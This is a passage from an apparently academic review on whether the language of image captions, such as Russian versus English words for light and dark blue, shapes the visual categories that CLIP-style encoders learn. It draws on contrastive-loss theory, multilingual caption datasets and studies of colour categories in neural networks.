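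A caption distribution covers everything that speakers might write about a picture, but a photograph on the web usually comes with a single text. The encoder can learn about the distribution only by generalising from many similar photographs. A common habit of writing "navy" for dark coats can therefore have a large effect on which images the encoder treats as alike, even though a single caption reading "a navy coat" has little.

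### Two blues in two languages

The table gives invented probabilities for how speakers of English and Russian might name two shades of blue. In this example, the shades are equally common and the caption is just a colour name.

| Language | Caption | Light blue image | Dark blue image |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "blue" | 80% | 80% |
| English | "light blue" | 20% | 0% |
| English | "dark blue" | 0% | 20% |
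| Russian | *goluboy* | 95% | 5% |
| Russian | *siniy* | 5% | 95% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions *P* and *Q*, we first take their average, *M*, and then calculate

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*t*) log₂[*P*(*t*)/*M*(*t*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*t*) log₂[*Q*(*t*)/*M*(*t*)]

The result ranges from 0 bits, when the distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no caption in common. It is also the average amount of information one caption gives about which of the two shades was in the picture.

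In English, "blue" doesn't help identify the shade, because speakers use it equally often for both. The other 20% of captions identify the shade with certainty, and each provides one bit of information. The divergence is therefore 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 bits. In Russian, each word has an average probability of 50%, so the divergence is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.5), or about 0.71 bits.

Training encourages the encoder to separate the shades in both languages. The ideal English model would separate them perfectly, because nobody in the example calls a dark blue image "light blue". The ideal score for that pair is therefore minus infinity, which no real encoder can reach. The languages differ in how much the loss rises if the encoder fails to separate the shades.

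Merging two inputs loses information about whatever accompanies them, and *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for f-Divergences* (2019) relates the amount lost to the divergence. For two equally common inputs, this amount is their Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by their combined share of the data. If the two blues make up 2% of all images, giving them the same embedding loses 0.004 bits per image in English and 0.014 bits in Russian. The lowest possible contrastive loss rises by the same amount if the batches are very large and the encoders are otherwise unrestricted. With a limited number of candidates, the match is only approximate. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that the loss then reflects a related quantity that cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. For CLIP's batches, this limit is 15 bits.

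Most captions don't name a colour. If only one in ten does, and the other nine are equally likely for both shades, the divergences shrink tenfold, to 0.02 bits for English and 0.07 for Russian. Russian captions still carry about 3.6 times as much information about the distinction, but the encoder loses very little by ignoring it in either language. How often writers mention colour can therefore matter more than where their language divides the shades. With these numbers, English captions that always named the colour would give the encoder more information about the distinction than Russian captions that named it one time in ten.

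The two languages differ in degree here because English speakers can mark the same distinction with modifiers. English would match the Russian figure if its speakers added "light" or "dark" about 71% of the time. The divergence would fall to zero only if English speakers never used a modifier or a word such as "navy", and nothing else in their captions varied with the shade.

The ideal score can also lead CLIP to prefer a name that people use less often. In the English example, "blue" is no likelier for a light blue image than for any other, so its score is just the constant. "Light blue" is twice as likely for that image as for an average one, so its score is higher. An ideal model would choose "light blue", although English speakers say "blue" four times as often. Anyone who uses CLIP's preferred label to find out what English speakers would normally say has to correct for how common each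 phrase is.

Even the Russian distinction may need only a small difference between embeddings. An ideal model's score for *goluboy* is higher for a light blue image than for a dark blue one by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the temperature has fallen to 0.01, a cosine difference of about 0.03 is enough to produce that gap. A test of the encoder would have to be sensitive enough to detect a difference that small.

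### Why the real effect may be smaller

Captions usually describe more than colour. If a light blue image shows a sky and a dark blue one shows a uniform, the words "sky" and "uniform" are enough to separate them in any language. Colour can also help the encoder recognise a sky, so training may preserve colour information that no caption mentions. To isolate the effect of colour words, an experimenter would have to compare images that differ only in colour, such as the same coat in two shades of blue.

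Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* that, for a simplified version of the contrastive loss, the best possible embeddings depend only on properties that captions mention and describe correctly. They then trained encoders on computer-generated scenes with captions. When captions named only an object's shape, the researchers could recover only shape from the image embeddings. When captions also gave the object's position, its colour became partly recoverable, because colour and position were related in these scenes.

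This theorem is about salience. It assumes that a caption preserves the exact value of anything it describes correctly, so it doesn't cover a word that groups many shades together. One of the experiments comes closer to the question about boundaries. Its scenes had objects and lights with continuously varying hues, but the captions gave only colour names. Cai and colleagues could still predict the hues fairly well from the image embeddings, with some loss of accuracy.

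The name alone could explain much of that result, even if the encoder kept no differences between shades with the same name. Suppose hues are spread evenly over a range that four names divide equally. Guessing the middle hue for each name would account for 94% of the variation in hue. To find out whether an encoder has merged the shades within a category, researchers would have to test its predictions within that category.

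Cai and colleagues also counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public collection of image–text pairs. On average, each colour word on their list appeared in 2.2% of captions, and each object word in 1.6%. These are shares of all captions, including those for pictures without the colour or object, so they don't measure how often people name a colour when it is in the picture.

Differences between images can also remain in parts of the embedding that captions don't affect. Two images have the same score against every caption if the difference between their embeddings is at right angles to every caption's embedding. If the captions occupy only some of the available dimensions, the images can differ in the others without changing the loss. These differences are limited because every embedding has length 1, so the more of an image's length is in the unused dimensions, the less is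 left for matching its caption.

The layers before the final embedding may keep more information than the embedding does. CLIP's vision encoder ends with a linear step that converts its internal features into the embedding it compares with text. Uesaka and colleagues trained a CLIP model on about 12 million captioned images, then trained simple classifiers on its features for 13 image datasets. The classifiers averaged 77.9% accuracy with the final embeddings and 81.0% with the features just before the last step. That step apparently discards or obscures some useful information, so two shades of a color might be close together in the final embedding but further apart one layer earlier.

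Limiting the number of dimensions, by contrast, makes language matter more. Uesaka and colleagues show that embeddings with *d* dimensions can exactly reproduce a table of ideal scores for many images and captions only if the table's rank, the number of independent patterns in it, is at most *d* + 1. Real collections probably contain many more patterns than that, so training has to approximate the table and is likely to sacrifice distinctions that barely affect the loss. The ideal English and Russian models would both separate the two blues if they had unlimited dimensions, but with too few, the English model is more likely to blur them.

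This difference would remain even with more data. A larger English collection contains more examples of "light blue" and "dark blue", which makes the pattern easier to learn. But if the proportions stay the same, the distinction still contributes the same amount to the average loss.

Engineers often alter images during training so that a model learns to ignore irrelevant changes. The original CLIP used only random crops, which leave colours as they are. *CLIP-Lite* (2021) describes a CLIP model whose training also included random colour changes and mirror-image flips. When the procedure flipped an image, it also swapped "left" and "right" in the caption, but the description mentions no such correction for colour words. In the invented example, if random changes turned one in five light blue images dark and one in five dark blue images light while the captions stayed the same, the divergence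 would fall from 0.71 to 0.22 bits in Russian and from 0.20 to 0.06 bits in English.

*SLIP* (2021) adds a caption-free task to CLIP's training, in which the encoder learns to match two altered versions of the same picture and distinguish them from other pictures. This can teach the encoder to separate images that people would describe identically. But training without captions doesn't necessarily treat colour neutrally. In their image experiments, van den Oord and colleagues converted the pictures to greyscale, so their encoder could not learn anything about hue. A caption-free model is a fair comparison for a model trained on Russian or English captions only if its training leaves colours intact.

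For captions to change which images a model treats as alike, training on them must also update the vision encoder. Engineers sometimes add languages to CLIP by training only a new text encoder, which leaves every image embedding unchanged.

### Fixed labels and generated captions

The same argument applies to models that learn from a fixed list of labels. Such a model outputs a probability for each label, and its loss is smallest when these match the true probabilities, *p*(label|*x*). If the only label for both shades is "blue", the two shades have the same label distribution and the divergence between them is zero. English captions would still give the model a reason to distinguish the shades, through modifiers, but a label list can remove that reason. Van den Oord and colleagues similarly note that features from image classification can lack information about colour and number, which is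 irrelevant to the labels but useful for writing captions.

Other models learn to generate captions by predicting each word from the image and the words before it. Their loss is smallest when their probabilities match *p*(*t*|*x*) itself, so again the model doesn't need to separate images with the same caption distribution. Merging two images also raises the lowest possible loss by the same amount as in the contrastive case, because it loses the same information about the text. In theory, then, switching from matching captions to generating them doesn't change how much a language's colour words matter.

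In practice, the two methods may learn different things first. A model that generates captions has to predict the exact words, including many that depend more on grammar or style than on the picture. Before settling on contrastive training, Radford and colleagues trained a caption generator, which learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Training the simpler model to match captions to images instead of predicting their words made it four times as efficient. These results concern how quickly models learn familiar object categories. When training stops, one model could still lack a distinction that both would eventually have learned.

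### Networks that learn categories

The caption-distribution argument identifies which images training gives a model an incentive to separate, but it explains little about the distances between them. Research on learned categorical perception addresses those distances more directly. When people or networks learn to sort items into categories, they may come to represent items from different categories as further apart (between-category separation) and items from the same category as closer together (within-category compression).

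In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (2018), Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues trained a small network on inputs from two categories, A and B. Each input was a list of features, each with two possible values. Some features always differed between A and B, and the rest were random. The network first learned to reconstruct the inputs without category names, and then learned to assign each input to A or B. After each stage, they recorded the distances between the network's internal representations.

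Naming had little effect when most features distinguished the categories, because the first stage had already separated them. With fewer distinguishing features, learning the names generally produced more separation and compression. The network gave more weight to the relevant features and less to the random ones. When very few features were relevant, compression became even stronger but separation weakened, because discarding so many random features shrank all the distances.

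Thériault and colleagues compare this to learning the words "cat" and "car". Someone who has seen many of both hardly needs the words to tell them apart. The comparison suggests that caption language will matter little to how vision encoders group objects that already look very different, such as a bottle and a large flat box. It should matter more for shades of blue, which vary continuously and are only one of many differences between photographs.

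Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019), in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, tested the model's predictions on people. Participants learned to sort unfamiliar black-and-white textures into "Kalamites" and "Lakamites", with feedback after every answer. The categories differed in three to six of the six pairs of tiny patterns that made up the textures. About half the participants learned to sort the textures with at least 80% accuracy. Afterwards, they judged textures from different categories to be more different than before and, to a lesser extent, textures from the same category to be more similar. Those who failed to learn showed no significant change, although they had seen as many textures and received as much feedback. Pairing pictures with names is therefore not enough, and a network must also use the distinction successfully before we can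 expect the distances between its representations of images to change.

A mathematical account by Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, predicts where the distances should grow. Suppose that *x* is a position in a series of images, such as shades from light to dark. *F*cat(*x*) measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change at that point, and *F*code(*x*) measures how strongly the network's internal activity responds to a small change in the image. For a network with many units and some noise in their activity, the cost of imperfect coding is approximately

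½ ∫ [*F*cat(*x*) / *F*code(*x*)] *p*(*x*) d*x*

where *p*(*x*) is how often each image occurs. Low sensitivity does the most damage where the categories change quickly. An efficient network therefore responds most strongly near boundaries, which stretches the distances there, and less strongly in the middle of a category, where small differences don't affect the answer.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's experiments fit this account. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and tested it on a series of images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. The distances between neighbouring images were roughly equal before training, but afterwards they were largest where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9. Another network learned to tell cats from dogs in 25,000 photographs. Its last layer mainly registered changes from cat to dog, while its early layers responded to visible details such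 as a tongue sticking out. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the early layers were hardly more categorical than in an untrained network, but the difference grew in layers closer to the output.

If caption training works similarly, an encoder's early layers should represent blues in much the same way whatever language the captions are in. Any difference should appear mainly in the later layers, so researchers who examine only the early layers could miss it.

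The theory also gives a rough estimate of how much more the Russian captions could stretch the space between shades. For a choice between two words, *F*cat is *p*′(*x*)² / [*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))], where *p*(*x*) is the probability of one of the words and *p*′(*x*) is how steeply it changes. In the invented English example, the 80% of captions that just use "blue" contribute nothing, so *F*cat is a fifth of what it would be if everyone chose between "light blue" and "dark blue". English speakers may also switch between the words less abruptly. In the Aberdeen experiment by Martinovic and colleagues, the switch took the controls 2.0 steps of the colour series and the Russian speakers 1.3. *F*cat depends on the square of the steepness, so at the English boundary it is about 0.2 × (1.3/2.0)², or 0.085, times the Russian figure. Distance is proportional to the square root of *F*cat, so the English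 captions would stretch the space between neighbouring shades about 30% as much as the Russian ones.

This estimate combines invented frequencies with measurements from a few dozen people, and it assumes that captions consist only of colour names. It also applies Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory to captions, although they developed it for fixed labels. Their later paper, *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), shows that minimising the usual loss for labels maximises the information that a network's internal activity carries about the categories. Extending the theory to captions is plausible because the contrastive loss similarly favours embeddings that carry information about captions. However, a caption contains many distinctions besides colour, and they all compete for the same dimensions.

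According to the same work, the greatest stretching usually falls near the category boundary but not exactly on it, especially when one category varies more than the other. *Siniy* and *goluboy* may well cover unequal ranges of shades. A test on a trained encoder that measured only the two shades on either side of the boundary could therefore miss the peak, so it would be safer to measure the distances along the whole series.

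## Do captions in different languages describe the same picture differently?

An encoder can learn different things from captions in two languages only if people describe the same pictures differently. They do so at least a little, since speakers of some languages mention the sky, plants or clothing more often than speakers of others. Researchers know much less about whether the words in captions group these things into different categories, because the two main studies of what people mention in captions translated all the captions into English before measuring them.

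### Two collections of native captions

A fair comparison needs captions of the same photographs, written by speakers in their own language rather than translated. *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) provides 261,375 such captions in 36 languages for 3,600 photographs, for testing captioning models. For nearly every language, about 100 of the photographs come from a region where people speak it. Two people usually described each photograph independently in each language.

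Thapliyal and colleagues wanted captions in a consistent style that didn't echo English wording. Each writer first rated a captioning model's English captions for 15 photographs. The writer then saw the photographs again, one at a time and without captions, and described each in the target language. By then, most people should have forgotten the exact English sentences. One Spanish writer mentioned the number 42 on a racing car, a detail missing from the English captions for that photograph.

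This procedure may make captions in different languages more alike than they are on the web. Every writer could read English, had just judged a batch of English captions and was following English instructions. Ordinary captions in two languages may therefore differ even if the Crossmodal-3600 captions show no difference.

*STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017) is a much larger collection, with 820,310 Japanese captions for the 164,062 photographs in MS-COCO, a widely used dataset that already had English captions. About 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions, five for each photograph, without consulting the English ones. With so many writers, one person's habits have little effect on the whole, but most of the photographs come from Europe and the United States or from people who live there.

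Yoshikawa and colleagues used the collection to train a Japanese caption generator. They compared it with an English caption generator whose output they translated into Japanese with Google Translate. On a standard measure of agreement with human captions, the Japanese generator scored 0.83 and the translated captions scored 0.32. For a picture of doughnuts, the translated caption described a "bundle" of food, while the Japanese generator named the doughnuts. Both generators used the same image network, which the researchers left unchanged during training, so the difference lay entirely in how the generators turned image features into words.

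### How much do other languages add?

Ye and colleagues compared the Crossmodal-3600 captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. GPT-4 translated them into English, and another language model converted each translation into a scene graph, which lists the objects in a caption, their attributes and the relations between them. "A small boat on a river" contains two objects, one attribute and one relation. They then combined the graphs of several captions for the same photograph, counting duplicates once. If writers in every language tended to mention the same things, captions from three languages should cover no more than an equal number from one language.

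| Captions combined | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| One language (average of all seven) | 2.98 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| English, French and Chinese | 3.71 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
| Three languages (average of all combinations) | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 |

Ye and colleagues report that the mixed-language sets contained 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes. These percentages compare the two averages in the table, although Ye and colleagues describe them as the gains from combining English with French and Chinese. The set of English, French and Chinese captions had 43% more objects, 56% more relations and 86% more attributes than the English set.

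These gains probably exaggerate the effect of language, because a third English caption would also have added something. Crossmodal-3600 has only two English captions per photograph, while a three-language set combines at least three captions. Ye and colleagues made a more even comparison in a small study of 30 photographs, with ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan. Combining English with Japanese captions gave only 8.4% more objects, 7.7% more relations and 6.5% more attributes than combining English captions with each other.

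Caption length also complicates the comparison. English writers mentioned the fewest objects, relations and attributes of the seven groups, but their captions averaged only about 50 characters, compared with 66 to 77 in French, German and Russian. In an earlier comparison of descriptions from paid online workers, the English ones were the longest, averaging 12.5 words, compared with 10.3 in Dutch and 8.8 in German (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017, *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*). German words are longer, but not by enough to reverse the order. Caption length may therefore depend more on the task and the people doing it than on the language.

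Ye and colleagues also report that captions in two languages share on average 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of their relations. They present this as a result for human captions, but the underlying numbers match those for captions that Google's Vertex service generated. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how much two sets of captions in the same language would share.

In another test, a simple classifier predicted the original language of each translated caption from its embedding. It was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4's translations retained few traces of the original languages. The result also suggests that it is very hard to tell a writer's language from a single translated caption without its picture. Differences in what people mention are slight and appear only across many captions.

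### Which things people mention

Berger and Ponti (2025), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, examined which things account for these tendencies. They used 31 of the languages in Crossmodal-3600, leaving out five whose Google translations they considered unreliable. They translated the captions into English and used software to match the nouns to 649 WordNet categories. They also checked by eye which of 25 broad categories, such as animals, furniture and sky, appeared in each photograph, and discarded mentions of anything that wasn't there. In a sample of 155 captions, the software correctly identified 240 of 247 mentions.

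For a language *l*, a category *o* and an image *i*, they defined salience as

salience(*l*, *o*, *i*) = (captions of *i* in *l* that mention *o*) / (all captions of *i* in *l*)

One photograph shows dancers in traditional Balinese costume. Both Indonesian captions mention dancers, so the salience of "dancer" in Indonesian is 1. Only one of the three Dutch captions does, so its Dutch salience is 1/3. Another Dutch caption mentions "people", and dancers count as people, so the Dutch salience of "person" is 2/3.

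When animals, food or people were visible, writers mentioned them about two-thirds of the time on average, and these categories ranked high in every language. Writers rarely mentioned bags (11%), clocks and watches (9%) or jewellery (7%). Mentions of the sky varied most between languages, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, followed by plants (7) and mountains (6). All three are often in the background, so writers in different languages seem to agree more on the main subject of a picture than on whether to describe its surroundings.

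Berger and Ponti then measured how much each pair of languages differed in salience across all the categories and photographs. This difference correlated weakly with the geographic distance between the languages (*r* = 0.34) and with their genetic distance, meaning how distantly related they are (*r* = 0.26). It did not correlate with "featural" distance (*r* = −0.01), which compares the sounds that languages use rather than their grammar or meaning. The result therefore doesn't show whether languages with similar word meanings produce similar captions.

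The study also looked at how specific the nouns were. A writer can call the same object "furniture", "a chair" or "an armchair". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues proposed in 1976 that people prefer a "basic level" between the very general and the very specific. In all 31 languages, most nouns fell in the middle of WordNet's hierarchy, between levels 5 and 10, as Rosch's theory predicts. But the captioners for Crossmodal-3600 had instructions to use names as specific as practical, such as "young boy" rather than "young child" or "person", which may have affected the result. WordNet may also have more categories at the middle levels. And because the hierarchy is English, it can't show whether another language has a different set of basic categories.

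### Japanese and English captions

Berger and Ponti describe Crossmodal-3600 as having only two writers per language, so an individual's habits could easily be mistaken for a feature of the language. They therefore compared Japanese and English using STAIR and the original MS-COCO captions. The table shows the categories with the largest differences. A ratio of 2 means that writers in one language mentioned the category twice as often as writers in the other.

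| More often in English | Ratio | More often in Japanese | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing implements | 2.06 | Clothing | 2.09 |
| Kitchen utensils | 1.43 | Body parts | 1.51 |
| Buildings | 1.42 | Mountains | 1.42 |
| Furniture | 1.39 | Musical instruments | 1.32 |
| Bodies of water | 1.27 | Bags | 1.18 |

All of these differences except the one for musical instruments were statistically significant. Clothing and body parts also showed the largest Japanese advantage in Crossmodal-3600, with ratios of 3.78 and 3.52. Berger and Ponti also compared individual garments and found that only shirts were significantly more salient in Japanese in both collections. The difference for clothing may therefore largely reflect a habit of mentioning shirts.

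These results only partly fit the popular idea that Japanese speakers pay more attention to context. In 2001, the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett found that Japanese viewers of animated underwater scenes said more about context and relationships than Americans did. Ye and colleagues also noticed more background objects in the Japanese captions in their small study. But in MS-COCO, people writing in English more often mentioned buildings, furniture and water, which are also often in the background.

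The instructions could explain some of the differences. Berger, Frermann and colleagues reproduce the rules for both collections in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (2023). English writers had to describe all the important parts of a scene and leave out unimportant details, which might have included a shirt. The Japanese rules limited writers to what was happening and visible, but didn't tell them to omit minor details. But different instructions can't easily explain why clothing also stood out in Crossmodal-3600, where everyone followed the same ones.

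### Language, culture or familiarity?

Speakers of different languages also tend to live in different places and know different things. Van Miltenburg and colleagues list six possible reasons for differences between captions: the design of the task, the intended audience, and the writers' individual characteristics, background knowledge, language and culture. They read Dutch, German and English descriptions of 1,014 photographs in the original languages and found several cases where knowledge mattered more than language.

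One photograph shows the back of a street organ in a Dutch shopping street. All five Dutch writers and two German ones recognised it. The American writers, who wrote in English, called it a yellow truck, a strange wooden trailer or an unusual vehicle. They didn't recognise the object, even though English has a name for it. Similarly, at least one Dutch writer mistook American football for rugby in each of seven pictures, and at least one American called rugby "soccer" or "football" in each of three pictures of rugby.

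In another photograph, three of the five American writers saw "tailgating", an informal party in the car park of a sports stadium. Dutch and German have no word for this, and the custom is uncommon in the Netherlands and Germany, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the missing word from that of the unfamiliar custom.

What writers consider normal also affects what they mention. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recount a case in which English writers described a woman in a photograph as Asian, while Chinese writers described her as middle-aged. In another project, Japanese writers called MS-COCO scenes "foreign" or "overseas" so often that the researchers changed the instructions to prevent it. These differences don't require the languages to have different categories, since English and Chinese speakers can both describe someone as Asian or as middle-aged.

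The picture often affects a caption more than the language does. Berger and colleagues measured how often writers used numbers in the original English, German, Chinese and Japanese text. When English writers used numbers for a photograph, German writers usually did too (*r* = 0.87). The correlation with English was 0.72 for Chinese and 0.68 for Japanese. In English, Chinese and Japanese, writers used numbers most often when there were about four objects, and they increasingly chose words such as "many" or "several" as the number of objects grew.

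Writers in different languages sometimes counted the people in a photograph differently. For one photograph, an English caption described a man gesturing to two women, while a Chinese caption said that three people were talking. Berger and colleagues found 46 photographs in which writers in different languages consistently used different numbers. Sometimes this was because one group of writers had divided the people by gender, age or role, while another had counted everyone together. Berger and colleagues suggest that the instructions or the writers' cultural backgrounds may explain the difference.

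Berger and Ponti also found that writers in most languages mentioned about as many things in photographs from home as in photographs from abroad, although those writing in Filipino, Vietnamese, Japanese and Thai mentioned more in photographs from home. Writers in all 31 languages, including English, mentioned more things in photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than in photographs from English-speaking areas. A model trained on Japanese web pages would therefore probably be trained on fuller descriptions than one trained on English pages, even if Japanese and English speakers described any given picture in the same way.

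The link between salience and geographic distance is also inconclusive, because neighbouring peoples often share food, landscapes and customs as well as related languages. Researchers could learn more by asking bilinguals to describe the same pictures in each of their languages, which would keep each person's knowledge constant. They could also compare speakers of one language in different countries, such as Spanish speakers in Spain and Mexico. If captions differed between the countries as much as they do between languages, language would be an unlikely explanation.

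An encoder learns from captions without any information about why the writers chose their words. If American writers call street organs "trucks", their captions give an encoder less training signal for separating the two, just as they would if English had a single word for both. A study could therefore find that changing the caption language changes a model's groupings, even though the cause was what the writers knew rather than what their words mean.

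### What translation hides

Ye and colleagues translated the captions into English, as did Berger and Ponti, because the software that extracts objects and relations works best in English and WordNet's categories are also English. But translation can erase a distinction, as when a *goluboy* coat and a *siniy* coat both become "blue".

Translation can also add a distinction that the writer didn't make. A Chinese writer can call both a bottle and a jar *ping* (瓶), but an English translation has to use one word or the other, and GPT-4 and Google Translate choose without seeing the picture. Ye and colleagues then merged words with similar meanings, including doubtful cases, which may have removed further distinctions.

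Ye and colleagues checked the translations in a way that would miss this problem. They asked 15 native speakers to rate a sample of the captions generated by LLaVA and Vertex, but none of the human captions. The average score was 4.68 out of 5, and the Russian raters judged every colour to be faithfully translated. A Russian speaker could reasonably accept "blue" as a translation of *goluboy* because the coat is blue, so the rating shows that the translation is accurate but not that it preserves the Russian distinction.

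Berger and Ponti acknowledge that translation may replace a category that has no English name with a more general one, and may lose cultural nuances. They accepted this in order to include more languages. Van Miltenburg and colleagues avoided the problem by working with the original text, but could compare only three closely related languages.

Translating captions from English into other languages causes a different problem. Developers often build training data this way. Berger and colleagues compared captions translated into German and Chinese with native captions in those languages, looking at features such as numbers, negation and the passive voice. In nine of ten comparisons, the translated captions were closer to the English originals than to the native captions. A model trained on captions translated into Chinese would therefore learn Chinese words largely from what English speakers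 chose to say.

To study boundaries directly, researchers need the original words and need everyone to name the same thing. For *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), He, Liao and colleagues asked Mandarin speakers to name one object in each of 1,319 photographs, and gathered an average of 20 names per object. An earlier project had collected English names for the same objects. Because the researchers specified which object to name, differences in salience matter much less. The two sets of names could be used to see which objects share a word in each language, as Malt and Sloman did with containers.

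He and colleagues also used their names to test whether people agree more about familiar objects. They found that familiarity can lead people to settle on one conventional name. For example, 21 of 23 speakers called a dog "dog", while speakers split over a polar bear, mainly between "polar bear" and "bear". But familiarity can also give people more names to choose from. Speakers called one woman "woman", "lady", "adult" and "tourist", among other names. Pictures of people received 7.2 different names on average, compared with 4.1 for animals and plants. So even when a language has a clear word for something, its speakers may not use it consistently.

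These names are less useful for colour because He and colleagues removed adjectives, so "black dog" became "dog". Crossmodal-3600 may be a better place to start, since it includes 7,200 captions originally written in Russian. Researchers could count how often the writers used *goluboy* or *siniy* for visibly blue things, and how often English writers added "light" or "dark" for the same things. This would show how much an encoder could learn about the difference between the two blues from real captions in each language.

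## Does caption training create new visual categories or sharpen existing ones?

Vision models trained without captions already group many colours and objects much as people do. Training on words tends to sharpen these groupings and make them more similar across models. It may also create some groupings whose members look quite different from each other. In most of the studies, the models being compared were trained on different photographs as well as different amounts of language, so the photographs may explain part of any difference between them. The studies compare training with and without captions or labels, or training with different sets of labels, but not training with captions in two languages.

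### Comparing models by which images they treat as alike

Researchers can't compare two encoders' embeddings number by number, because each encoder arranges its embedding space differently, often with a different number of dimensions. Representational similarity analysis, which Wang, Qin and Liu used on words in 81 languages, compares distances instead. Researchers list the distance between every pair of pictures in each encoder, then correlate the two lists.

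Suppose one encoder places photographs of a light blue mug and a dark blue mug 2 units apart, and both of them 6 units from a photograph of a green mug. If a second encoder gives distances of 20 and 60 for the same pairs, its distances correlate perfectly with the first encoder's, since only the scale differs. If a third encoder places the light blue mug closer to the green one than to the dark blue one, its distances will correlate less well with those of the other two.

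In *Does language help generalization in vision models?*, Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021) applied this method to networks with the same basic design, ResNet-50. They measured the distances between ImageNet's 1,000 categories in each network. These distances were similar across the networks trained only on labelled images. They were different in four networks trained on images or video with text, including CLIP, and more different still in text-only models. Devillers and colleagues concluded that language had changed how the networks arranged the categories. But CLIP was trained on 400 million images and the standard network on 1.3 million, so some of the difference could be due to the images rather than the language.

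As with the piles of containers, overall agreement can be close even when one boundary differs. A thousand categories make 499,500 pairs, so a shift in a few hundred of them would hardly change the result.

### Colour categories with and without language

Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, tested hues all the way round a colour circle. They compared 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. They showed each network plain patches of colour that differed only in hue, on a grey background. They then measured how differently every layer responded to each pair of hues, and used this to estimate where the network's colour categories lay.

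In the first layer, networks trained with and without language had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, which Gokan and Shapiro attribute to efficient coding of the colours in the training images. Networks trained with language converged on similar colour categories after very little training, and their representations of colour changed more gradually from layer to layer. Language strengthened minor distinctions that networks also made without it, rather than adding new categories.

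These results come from a conference abstract, which reports no effect sizes and does not name the networks or the language of their captions. All the patches were also equally bright, so the experiment couldn't reveal the Russian distinction between *goluboy* and *siniy*, two blues that differ mainly in lightness.

Even if language only strengthens existing distinctions, the choice of language could still matter. If training on Russian captions widened a small existing difference between light and dark blue, and training on English captions left it small, the two encoders would have different categories.

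*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) measured how closely networks' colour categories match human ones. It compared two CLIP models with two networks of the same designs trained to recognise ImageNet's objects. Object recognisers can't name colours, so Akbarinia trained a simple classifier on each network's features to pick the odd one out of four images that differed only in colour. Akbarinia then tested the classifier on sets with no right answer. Two images showed the same test colour, such as turquoise, while the other two showed a typical green and a typical blue. If the classifier picked the green image, it had grouped turquoise with blue. Akbarinia repeated this with every pair of eight typical colours and 2,904 shapes, giving 162,624 trials per test colour.

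The ImageNet networks put up to 76% of 209 colour chips in the same category as people did. CLIP's vision layers reached 89%. CLIP reached 95% when it chose among phrases such as "This is a red shape", a test that also uses its text encoder. Akbarinia concludes that most of the human pattern of colour categories can arise without language, and that colour words help to shape the rest.

Some of this agreement follows from the way computers encode colour. Assigning each chip to the typical colour with the nearest red, green and blue values matched people's categories 68% of the time. But when Akbarinia counted only confident assignments, this rule's score fell to about a third, while the networks' scores hardly changed. The networks therefore seem to have clearer categories than the raw colour values.

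A text encoder can also add a boundary that is missing from the image features. In a picture of a rainbow, the middle layers of one network grouped almost the whole range from pink to purple as "purple". When the labels came from the text encoder, pink and purple were separated the way people see them.

CLIP's advantage over the ImageNet networks need not come from language, because the two kinds of network were also trained on different photographs and for different tasks. In a second experiment, Akbarinia tested 24 networks that differed in the task they had learned. They shared one design and one set of about four million training images, mostly of indoor scenes. Their best agreement with human colour categories ranged from 16% to 82%, a spread five times the gap between CLIP's vision layers and the ImageNet networks. Networks that classified objects did well, but so did some trained on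 tasks that involve no naming, such as finding edges in three dimensions. Networks trained to find edges in the flat picture scored close to chance.

Akbarinia also counts the ImageNet networks as free of language, although they learned from category names that people had chosen. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes colour categories in the same kind of network. Few of ImageNet's labels are about colour, so these results show that networks can develop colour categories without colour words, but not what a network would do without any words. The networks trained on depth and edges are better evidence for that.

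Both the CLIP and the ImageNet networks matched human colour categories most closely in their middle layers and less closely in the last one. In Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's experiments, by contrast, categories became clearer towards the output. Those networks had to output the categories being studied, whereas an object recogniser doesn't have to preserve colour categories through to the last layer. A comparison of Russian and English captions should therefore examine every layer.

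Better agreement with people on this test also means agreement with one way of dividing colours into eight categories: pink, red, orange, brown, yellow, green, blue and purple. Because blue is a single category, an encoder that separated *goluboy* from *siniy* would not score higher for doing so. The test also uses uniform shapes on a grey background, which are easier than real scenes. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) traces CLIP's weaknesses with colour to its individual units. Many of these respond to written text in the image, while fewer respond to a colour both as a word and as a visual property.

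### Matching people's judgements and brain activity

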